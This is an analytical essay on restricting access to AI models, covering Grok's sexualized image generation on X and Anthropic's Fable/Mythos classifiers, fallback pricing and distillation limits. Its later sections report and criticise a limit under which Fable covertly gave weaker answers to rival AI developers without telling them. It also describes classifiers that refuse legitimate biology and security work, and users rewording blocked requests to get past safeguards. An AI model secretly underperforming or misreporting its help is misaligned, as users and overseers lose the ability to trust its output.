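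| Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | sexualized men, women or children | 65% |
| Jan 1 – 7 | Conger and colleagues | sexualized women | at least 41% |
| One day in early January | Oh | sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| Jan 13 – 14 | AI Forensics | people in minimal clothing | below 10% |
| Feb 19 – Mar 27 | Fontana and colleagues | explicit requests that Grok fulfilled | about 3% (of conversations) |

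Only the two figures in AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) can be compared directly. They show a large improvement on X, but the paywall alone probably did not cause it. Excluding most users reduces the number of images of every kind, but it lowers the sexualized share only if subscribers ask for different things than other users do. Just after the limit began, AI Forensics' lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, saw the same kinds of prompts and results, "just fewer than before" (Daily Dot). X may have tightened its filters over the next few days, before announcing the change.

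AI Forensics also found that Grok's own app and website produced far more explicit images than X did. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the group analyzed 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. By then, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

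Fontana and colleagues studied X over a longer period. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok and could analyze 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some may have been consensual. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted appeared to be private individuals, although the model often misjudged who was a public figure.

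The researchers have no data from before the paywall, so they cannot say whether abuse had fallen, but their results do bear on whether the paywall helped X trace abusers. X had limited image generation in Grok's replies to subscribers more than a month earlier, so the people making these requests had presumably paid. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, with 170 repeat users accounting for 56 percent of them and nine users for 20 percent. Those nine averaged 34 cases each in 37 days, and probably made more, since the researchers saw only a sample. If X was using payment records to find abusers, these nine should have been the easiest to stop.

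In April, NBC News still found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month.

### The investigations

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision on whether X broke the law. Ofcom opened its investigation on January 12. On February 3 it said UK law limited its power to examine images made by standalone chatbots, and that its investigation did not include xAI (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). The investigation therefore covers the spread of images on X but not the separate app and website that produced the most explicit ones. Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

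In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to block the site in the UK.

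The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The paywall therefore looks improvised, since X had apparently not worked out beforehand which users or uses were dangerous.

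An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Regulators in India, Malaysia and France had also opened inquiries by January 9, according to Nolan.

### What payment proves about a user

A successful payment shows that someone has a working payment method and is willing to pay. It may give the police a lead, because a bank often knows who its customer is. But it does not establish the user's name or what they plan to do.

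In December 2025, a month before the paywall, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could pay for the blue tick that marks an account as "verified" without X meaningfully checking who they were (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US government applied in September 2026 to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

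An identity check, such as matching a passport to a live photo, would make tracing much more credible. It would also stop a banned user from returning with another card. But a verified user can still abuse the tool. A company can also ask why a customer needs an ability and check whether their job supports the answer, as OpenAI does for some cybersecurity work.

Checking a customer's purpose in advance would be less useful for photo editing, because the same subscriber can make a harmless edit and an abusive one within a minute. X would do better to judge each request. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photo, before Grok posts anything, because a request to change someone's outfit may look innocent without that context.

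Price is an especially poor filter for this kind of abuse. It discourages casual users, most of whom would have made harmless images, and lets in anyone who wants the tool enough to pay, including the most persistent abusers.

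## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable: one model at two levels of restriction

X treated payment as a sign that it could trust a user. Since June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separated trust from payment by selling one model under two names at the same price. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, but only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on hacking and biology. The arrangement grew out of Anthropic's decision not to sell an earlier model to the public.

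### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, described "a striking leap" in test scores. Only a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software could use the model, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that customers sent to the model and $125 per million tokens that it wrote, and offered up to $100 million in credits.

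Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

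Skeptics suspected that Anthropic restricted the model for commercial reasons. It might have lacked the computing capacity to serve everybody, wanted to keep rivals from distilling the model, or used the restriction to win large enterprise customers. Others dismissed the warnings as marketing. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson sympathized with the skeptics but accepted that the model was probably better at hacking and that a cautious release was justified.

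Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that Anthropic had restricted access because it lacked computing capacity. The suspicion was reasonable, because two months later Anthropic openly rationed its next model for that reason. But a shortage explains only why Anthropic admitted few customers, not why it chose security teams. A company short of chips can raise its price or keep a waiting list without selecting customers by the work they do.

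The restriction protected Mythos Preview from distillation because rivals without access couldn't train their own models on its outputs. Nine weeks later, Anthropic put a model of similar strength on general sale with a filter against distillation. Preventing distillation therefore didn't require a long restriction on public access, although Anthropic may have been waiting for the filter to be ready.

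Enterprise sales probably played some part in the decision. Glasswing put Anthropic's best model in front of organizations that cared a great deal about security, and the credits also worked as a free trial. But when Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview in June, it cut the price for these customers by 60 percent, which a company would be unlikely to do if it had restricted access to find the buyers who would pay most. The model's danger best explains which organizations got access, though the other motives may have made the decision easier.

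### What Fable 5 withholds

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, both at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two models share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The difference is the classifiers around Fable. A US government order soon forced Anthropic to switch off both models, and Fable 5 returned in July with a stronger cyber classifier.

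Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. They also look for work on rival AI models, which falls under a separate limit. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, can answer instead. Anthropic's apps make this switch automatically and notify the user. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason code unless they have turned on the fallback.

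The cyber classifier covers offensive hacking in general. With the safeguards set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
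| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to attacks | allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls the extra blocking in the last two groups a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a dangerous one. Anthropic deliberately made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

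The line between the two middle groups depends partly on what other companies sell. Anthropic tries to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and sees little reason to withhold what those models already do. This makes sense for safety, because an attacker gains little from an ability that is available elsewhere. But a seller can also charge the most for an ability that no competitor offers.

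Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It worried that well-funded attackers could use the model for risky research, so it now sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. In one test, Mythos models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They beat specialized protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

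That evidence supports some restriction on biology, but hardly one that covers most of the subject. Anthropic admitted that it had accepted "overly broad safeguards" to release Fable sooner. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

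Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. The average can be that low even if the safeguards trigger far more often for a few professions. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4 percent of sessions, and all of their sessions trigger a fallback, compared with one in 200 for everyone else. The overall rate is then about 4.5 percent, even though the specialists never complete a session on the model they chose.

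Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers to whom it had promised by contract that it would keep nothing. It said it needed the data to find false positives and to detect new attacks, some of which only become visible across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

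### What a fallback costs the customer

Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. At first, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, if Fable refused a request before writing anything and Opus answered instead, customers paid only for Opus's answer, at the Opus rate.

By September the rule had changed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out charges for refused requests in three categories: biology, work on competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The customer pays Fable's rate for the text sent and pays separately for any Opus answer. Refused cybersecurity requests remain free if Fable hasn't started writing. If a classifier interrupts Fable partway through an answer on any subject, the customer pays for the text already written.

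The table shows the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens and a 2,000-token answer, using the prices of Fable 5.1, the version on sale in September. It excludes discounts for repeated text and assumes that both fallback Opus models cost half as much as Fable.

| What happens | Charge for Fable | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $0.20 | none | $0.20 |
| Cyber block before Fable writes anything | none | $0.10 | $0.10 |
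| Biology block before Fable writes anything | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Block after Fable writes 1,000 tokens, and Opus starts again | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.25 |

A biologist can therefore pay the full Fable price for an answer from Opus. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose to charge only in categories with few false positives. The charge would make sending thousands of test requests more expensive. If Anthropic had mainly wanted the money, it would probably have charged for cyber refusals too.

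Even with "few false positives," the classifiers may refuse legitimate questions. Anthropic counts a refusal as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to catch the request, and the biology classifier is meant to catch a large fraction of dual-use questions. A drug researcher with a legitimate question may therefore be paying for a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct.

After a classifier causes a switch from Fable 5 to Opus, the apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers also read files and search results, so something the user never typed can cause the switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead.

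### What equal prices rule out

In the usual damaged-good scheme, customers pay extra for the missing function, as VeriSign's customers did for strong encryption. Anthropic vets Mythos customers and could easily charge them more, but it charges no such premium.

In the earlier example of professionals and ordinary users, adding a cheaper reduced version raised the company's revenue from 10,000 to 14,200. If the company has to charge the same for both versions, it can set the price at 100 and earn 10,000 from professionals, or at 18 and earn 7,200 from everyone, so the reduced version adds nothing to its revenue. Equal prices also remove one reason to keep a restriction after the danger has passed, since the company has no premium to lose.

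The fallback reduces Anthropic's revenue from some requests. When the cyber classifier stops Fable before it writes anything, Anthropic earns half what it would have earned from a Fable answer of the same length. The loss is real if Anthropic has spare computing capacity, but may be much smaller if it doesn't, because passing requests to a smaller model frees capacity for other customers.

List prices aren't conclusive. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and Mythos may attract customers who later buy a lot of other work from Anthropic. Before June, Anthropic's strongest model was available only to selected organizations, at five times the price of Opus.

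Anthropic can also sell the withheld abilities as part of another product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions explains that Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a service that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it, without the vetting that direct access to Mythos requires. There is a good safety reason for this, since a service that only scans code and proposes repairs is harder to misuse than a model that will take any instruction. But the plan also gives companies the use of abilities that are withheld from Fable, even though Fable has the same price per token as Mythos.

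A start-up with a competing code scanner would have to pass Anthropic's vetting to build on the same model. That vetting could foreclose competition if Anthropic were slow to approve competitors or turned them away. There is no evidence here that it has done either, and competitors can build on Fable 5.1, which can now search source code for flaws.

### The limit on distillation

The distillation classifier differs from the other two because the requests it targets can be harmless in themselves. Someone who wants to copy Fable might ask it thousands of ordinary coding questions.

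Anthropic's safety argument is that developers in authoritarian countries have made large-scale attempts to copy Claude and could release the result without safeguards. A copy would lack Fable's classifiers, so it could undo much of Anthropic's safety work on cyber and biology. The argument is plausible, but the danger is indirect, because Fable hands hacking and biology requests to Opus and a copier would mostly collect Fable's answers on other subjects. Those answers could still matter, since a model that becomes much better at programming may also become better at hacking.

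The commercial argument is simpler. Thompson points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and that open competitors, mostly Chinese, then distill those models. If the free copies become good enough, the original developers may never recover their costs, even if the copies are perfectly safe.

Safety and revenue justify different limits on distillation. A limit aimed only at safety would depend on who was copying the model, what the copy could do and what safeguards its owner would add, so it might exempt a careful company in a democratic country. A limit aimed at revenue would stop every serious competitor, however careful. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences but describes no similar route for distillation.

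The block on extracting the model's reasoning looks more commercial than the rest. Anthropic's models work through a problem in text before they answer, and that text would help someone train a copy. Showing how the model solved a harmless problem doesn't directly endanger anybody, so the safety case depends entirely on what a copier might do later. Developers can trigger the block by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output, which many do for ordinary purposes such as checking an answer. The request then fails, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for it, and the developer pays for the text sent. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or a summary of the reasoning.

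### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has updated the pair twice since June:

| Version | Release date in 2026 | Input and output price | Who could use Mythos directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | $25 and $125 | Glasswing participants |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | $10 and $50 | Glasswing partners, with some biology researchers to follow |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | $10 and $50 | certain US organizations in trusted-access programs |
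| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | $8 and $40 | organizations approved for cybersecurity or life sciences work |

In September, Mythos was available only to US organizations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic was already admitting life scientists through a verification program and said cyber access through a similar program would come "in the near future". By November, organizations could apply for Mythos through either program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had thus moved from choosing partners toward taking applications, as it had promised in June.

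Anthropic had also promised to reduce false positives, and it made clear progress. It revised the biology classifier on August 6. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure reductions from safeguards it had deliberately made strict.

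The most important change was that Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. It still refused to look for them in compiled programs, the form that runs on a computer. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is imperfect, since anyone can read open-source code and some defenders need to examine programs they didn't write. But the change gave Fable customers a valuable professional function at no extra charge, and a company trying to push professionals toward a premium product would have been reluctant to offer that.

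Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and its classifiers still triggered more often than those on the cheaper Opus 5. Anthropic also continued to advise against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. It moved the biology fallback up to Opus 5 but left the cyber fallback at Opus 4.8. Because Mythos had improved, users saw a larger drop in quality when a cyber request was blocked than they had in June.

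Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that Opus will answer many cyber and biology queries. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Wider access therefore depends increasingly on how quickly and fairly Anthropic handles applications, not only on the classifiers.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) puts the November price cut at 20 percent for both models. The cut may not make every job cheaper. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at the highest effort setting. The cut also brought Fable 5.2's price below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic faced competition on price.

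### Thompson's argument that safety and business coincide

Soon after the June launch, Thompson argued that companies like Anthropic can't prosper for long by selling a model that others build into their products, because customers can replace one model with another. In his view, these companies need to own the software people use directly, and they need records of real work to improve their models. He thinks this explains why they sell subscriptions so cheaply, and he cites an estimate that a $200 plan bought $8,000 worth of Claude tokens.

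Thompson then noticed that each of Anthropic's safety policies was also good for its business, which he called "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". The company kept customer data for 30 days to catch attackers. It restricted distillation to prevent unsafe copies, and at first it planned to secretly make Fable worse at helping to build rival models. Thompson expected Anthropic to go further by restricting the API while offering the model's abilities through its own specialized products, and perhaps by training on the retained data.

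Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they take the dangers more seriously than anyone else, and that this belief lets them justify almost any policy that gives the company more control. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. Because Thompson already accepts that the leaders are sincere, proof of their good intentions would not refute his argument.

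A defender of Anthropic can first argue that a company choosing its safeguards for profit would be unlikely to begin with ones that lost it revenue and customers. Anthropic charged Mythos customers the same as everyone else, though it could clearly have charged them more. It earned less per answer when it sent cyber requests to Opus, and it discouraged customers in a wealthy industry by telling drug developers not to rely on Fable. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

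Events since June have also gone against part of Thompson's forecast. Anthropic's new system for business customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is designed to check for misuse while the data stays on the customer's own computers. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data. This suggests that Anthropic wanted the monitoring more than the data, or at least that it valued these customers more than their data. Claude Security fits the forecast better, since it is Anthropic's own product and offers Mythos's abilities.

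The overlap between safety and profit is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company in a competitive market tends to drop safety measures it can't afford, so the ones that last are usually compatible with its business. Some of them still prevent real harm. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic kept a safeguard at a serious and lasting cost to its business.

The broad classifiers of June might have been such a case, but Anthropic narrowed them within three months, as it had said from the start it would. Better classifiers can block fewer harmless requests without letting more attackers through. The company was also losing goodwill among customers and facing strong rivals. The change served safety research, defenders and sales alike, which fits the pattern Thompson described, except that this time the product became less restricted.

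## Anthropic's limit on building rival models

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever its classifiers for hacking, biology or distillation sent a request to a weaker model. But Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* drew attention to a fourth restriction, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. Fable would deliberately give weaker help to people developing the most advanced language models, and Anthropic would not tell them.

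The original card, which Stratechery quotes, gave three examples of the work Anthropic had in mind: pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a model during its first stage of training; infrastructure for spreading training across many chips; and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

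Anthropic also named some ways it could weaken the answers. It could change the prompt before it reaches the model, fine-tune a small part of the model, or use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that push a model's internal activity toward or away from some behavior. With any of these methods, Fable would still answer, and the customer would still pay Fable's price.

A hidden limit is hard to explain as price discrimination. IBM's customers could compare two printers and pay more for the faster one, but nobody pays extra to avoid a restriction they can't see. Anthropic also described no paid way around the limit. If the limit had a commercial purpose, it was more likely foreclosure, which means making it harder for rivals to compete.

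### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's safety argument for the limit was that Fable could help other developers build powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company had raised this concern in a risk report in February 2026, four months before the launch, so the argument predates the criticism. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

Anthropic had weaker evidence for that risk than for hacking, where it had working exploits. In the same card, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress because of AI. A model can help a rival greatly without doubling anyone's pace, but the card doesn't show how much Fable would have helped.

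Anthropic also argued that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. A contract deters only people who intend to keep it, so a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is true, but it would also be true for a company that cared only about revenue. The terms forbid all competing models, however safe, so enforcing them stops both reckless developers and those who simply want to compete. This makes Anthropic's motive hard to determine.

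Anthropic's own labels suggest, but don't prove, that competition helped define this category. In its developer documentation, Anthropic describes flagged cybersecurity and biology requests as ones that could enable harm, but flagged requests in this category as ones that could help develop "competing AI models". It also calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the revised system card. This wording may simply reflect the contract that entitles Anthropic to refuse these requests. As with distillation, Anthropic describes no verification program through which a careful developer could be exempted from the limit.

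After the launch, Anthropic added a national security argument. It told Fortune that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimize their own chips. This reason is more specific than the others and resembles the government's case for export controls. It would justify blocking work on adversaries' chips, but not blocking a university's work on training software for ordinary chips.

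### Whether Anthropic's own researchers were exempt

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The system card largely supports his claim about Anthropic's own use. In it, Anthropic lists the limit among Fable's safeguards and describes its staff using Mythos 5, the less restricted version, extensively before release, for example to investigate a way of steering a model and to strengthen a system for testing models. Anthropic's researchers therefore seem to have worked without the limit, although this is an inference from how they used Mythos rather than an announced exemption.

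Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI but everyone else should be able to. He thought this would keep the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader and so advance it. Howard was right, though, that Anthropic's limit slowed only other companies. If Anthropic stayed ahead and kept working at the same speed, the most advanced models would improve as fast as before, and the main effect would be a wider gap between Anthropic and everyone else. That gap could give Anthropic time to be more careful, but only if it chose to use the time that way.

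### Mistakes that nobody could report

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, asked why AI research was the one area without a visible classifier. He called the hidden limit a market entrenchment tactic, and could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If many people agreed with Ball, Anthropic's better-supported restrictions on hacking and biology would lose credibility too.

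The limit could also have affected people who weren't competing with Anthropic. Safety researchers often train and modify language models, and their code can look much like a rival's. Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. A team training a large medical model needs some of the same software as a company training a chatbot, so the limit could have affected it even though Anthropic had not restricted medical AI as such.

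The blogger mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that training code doesn't show how large the finished model will be. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent did little to address this concern, because it measured how often the limit would apply, not how often it would apply to the wrong person. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate.

The estimate for organizations left plenty of room for mistakes. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on competition in AI, puts Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000. If Anthropic counted organizations the same way, 0.1 percent would be about 300, far more than the number of companies training leading models.

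A user who received a weakened answer could easily have blamed a hard problem or a badly written prompt. Anthropic would then have lost a useful source of corrections, because it relies partly on complaints to find harmless requests that its classifiers block. Weakening one ability without disturbing others was also evidently difficult. Anthropic says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

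The secrecy also mattered to the US government. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Thompson argued in Stratechery that Anthropic had confirmed some of its critics' worst fears by showing that it could and would secretly alter a model to get the policy it wanted.

### The case for hiding a limit

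Anthropic defended its original decision to hide the limit even as it reversed that decision. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until a version gets through. A visible classifier therefore needs a wide safety margin and takes time to make robust. With a hidden limit, users don't know which attempts have failed, so Anthropic could target a narrower set of requests and release Fable sooner, with very few false positives.

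The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when applied to a large AI company, which would have known about the limit from the system card and could have tested Fable on tasks with measurable results, such as how fast a piece of training code runs. A slightly worse research suggestion would be much harder to detect, especially without an unrestricted version for comparison. Anthropic had also accepted the drawbacks of visible safeguards for hacking and biology, where a determined attacker could do more obvious harm.

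A limit that wrongly affects fewer people can still do more damage. Suppose a hidden limit wrongly affects 10 researchers, who each spend two days following poor advice, while a visible one wrongly affects 1,000, who each lose a minute switching models. The hidden limit wastes 20 working days in total, and the visible one about two.

### The reversal and what remains

Anthropic announced on June 10, the day after the launch, that it would make the limit visible. It apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. On June 11 it revised the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections.

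Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. The blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons to keep its best model from rival developers, and that hiding the limit had been the serious mistake. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust.

Anthropic has since extended the visible limit to Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

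| Model | Limit on frontier development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | hidden | Fable gives a weaker answer |
| Fable 5 after the reversal, and Fable 5.1 | visible | an Opus model can answer |
| Opus 5 | none | not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | visible | Opus 5 can answer |

The terms of service forbid using any Claude model to build a competitor, but Anthropic enforces them with this classifier only on its stronger models. This choice fits the concern about speeding up AI development better than a wish to enforce the contract. It is only modest evidence of that concern, because a company that wanted to deny rivals only its most useful tools could make the same choice.

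For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic now describes the restricted work as a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training, chip design and writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that makes a chip perform one calculation efficiently. Restricting work on non-standard chips fits the national security argument, although an American start-up's chip might be non-standard too.

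By September, Anthropic was reporting that false positives in this category were among its lowest, despite its warning in June. It gave no figures. Its documentation still says that harmless machine learning work can trigger the classifier, and developers pay for the requests refused this way.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology on the product page, and it recommends the model for machine learning research in which the model runs experiments and improves the results. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic removed the limit, since it also left the limit out of the June launch post. Still, the recommendation shows that Anthropic wants customers who do machine learning, as long as they stay out of the restricted area.

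### When a supplier gains by weakening its customers

Foreclosure can be profitable when a supplier competes with its own customers. Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that make programming tools, and it also sells its own tool, Claude Code. If it gave those companies worse access, some of their users would move to Claude Code, but the companies might also buy less access or switch to another supplier's model. Suppose worse access brought Anthropic 10 users, each worth $40 in profit, but reduced its profit from selling access by $300. Anthropic would gain $100. If the companies could switch easily and the reduction were $1,000 instead, Anthropic would lose $600 overall.

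Besanson's first proposition turns this into a formal condition. The supplier gives its own product better service than its rivals get when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side measures what the supplier gains by shifting quality from its rivals to itself. In it, α is the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the supplier's profit per customer on its own product, S is that product's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the access revenue the supplier gives up. In it, p is what a rival pays for access, ρ is the probability that the rival enters the market, q is the quality of service the rival receives, and η is the percentage fall in ρ when q falls by 1 percent.

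Suppose the AI model provides 40 percent of a product's quality, and the supplier earns 2 per customer and has half the market. Four rivals have a tenth each. The left side is 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each rival would pay 0.2 for access and has a 50 percent chance of entering.

At Besanson's baseline cost of providing quality, if rivals respond weakly to quality (η = 0.14), the supplier does best by giving itself a quality of 0.2 and its rivals 0.1. The right side is then 0.14, so the condition holds. If η is 0.48, the supplier does best by giving everyone 0.2. The right side rises to 0.24, and the supplier no longer favors its own product.

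Besanson assumes a single supplier, identical rivals, and customers who choose between products according to a standard formula based on quality and price. Besanson argues that other formulas would change the details but not the basic tradeoff. Assuming a single supplier is a bigger simplification, and Besanson acknowledges that the incentive weakens where customers can easily switch between models, which request-routing software increasingly lets them do.

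### How well the model fits this case

In Besanson's analysis, rivals build the supplier's model into the products they sell. The developers that Anthropic wanted to limit make their own models and would use Fable mainly as a tool for their engineers. Fable might therefore add little to the quality of a large competitor's product, though it could matter more to a small company with few engineers. Any gain to Anthropic would also come later, when a rival's next model turned out worse than it would have been without the limit.

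Anthropic would then have to share that gain with its other competitors. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of the market for business access to language models at 32 percent in spring 2026, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI and 20 percent for Google. If one developer fell behind, many of its customers would go to OpenAI or Google. Developers also had alternatives to Fable. It led the public models in June, but by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows in Anthropic's own comparison.

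However, Anthropic had few sales to lose. Losing every request in the restricted area would cut its traffic by about 0.03 percent, so even a small advantage over rivals could have made the limit profitable.

Besanson's model fits programming tools much better, and Besanson rates Anthropic's incentive to favor its own product as elevated there and low in consumer apps. Besanson found no public evidence in April 2026 that Anthropic was treating Claude Code's competitors worse. The ratings deserve caution. Besanson reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, but the formula gives less than 0.09 with the values listed for Google, whatever the market shares. The condition doesn't depend on these estimates.

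The limit on frontier development does not apply to ordinary programming tools, which is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic designed it to win customers quickly. mkotlikov feared that Anthropic would later extend the limit to other software companies. The legal technology companies Harvey and Legora, for example, build on Claude and compete with Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose work agent. Anthropic's documentation still applies the limit only to competing AI models.

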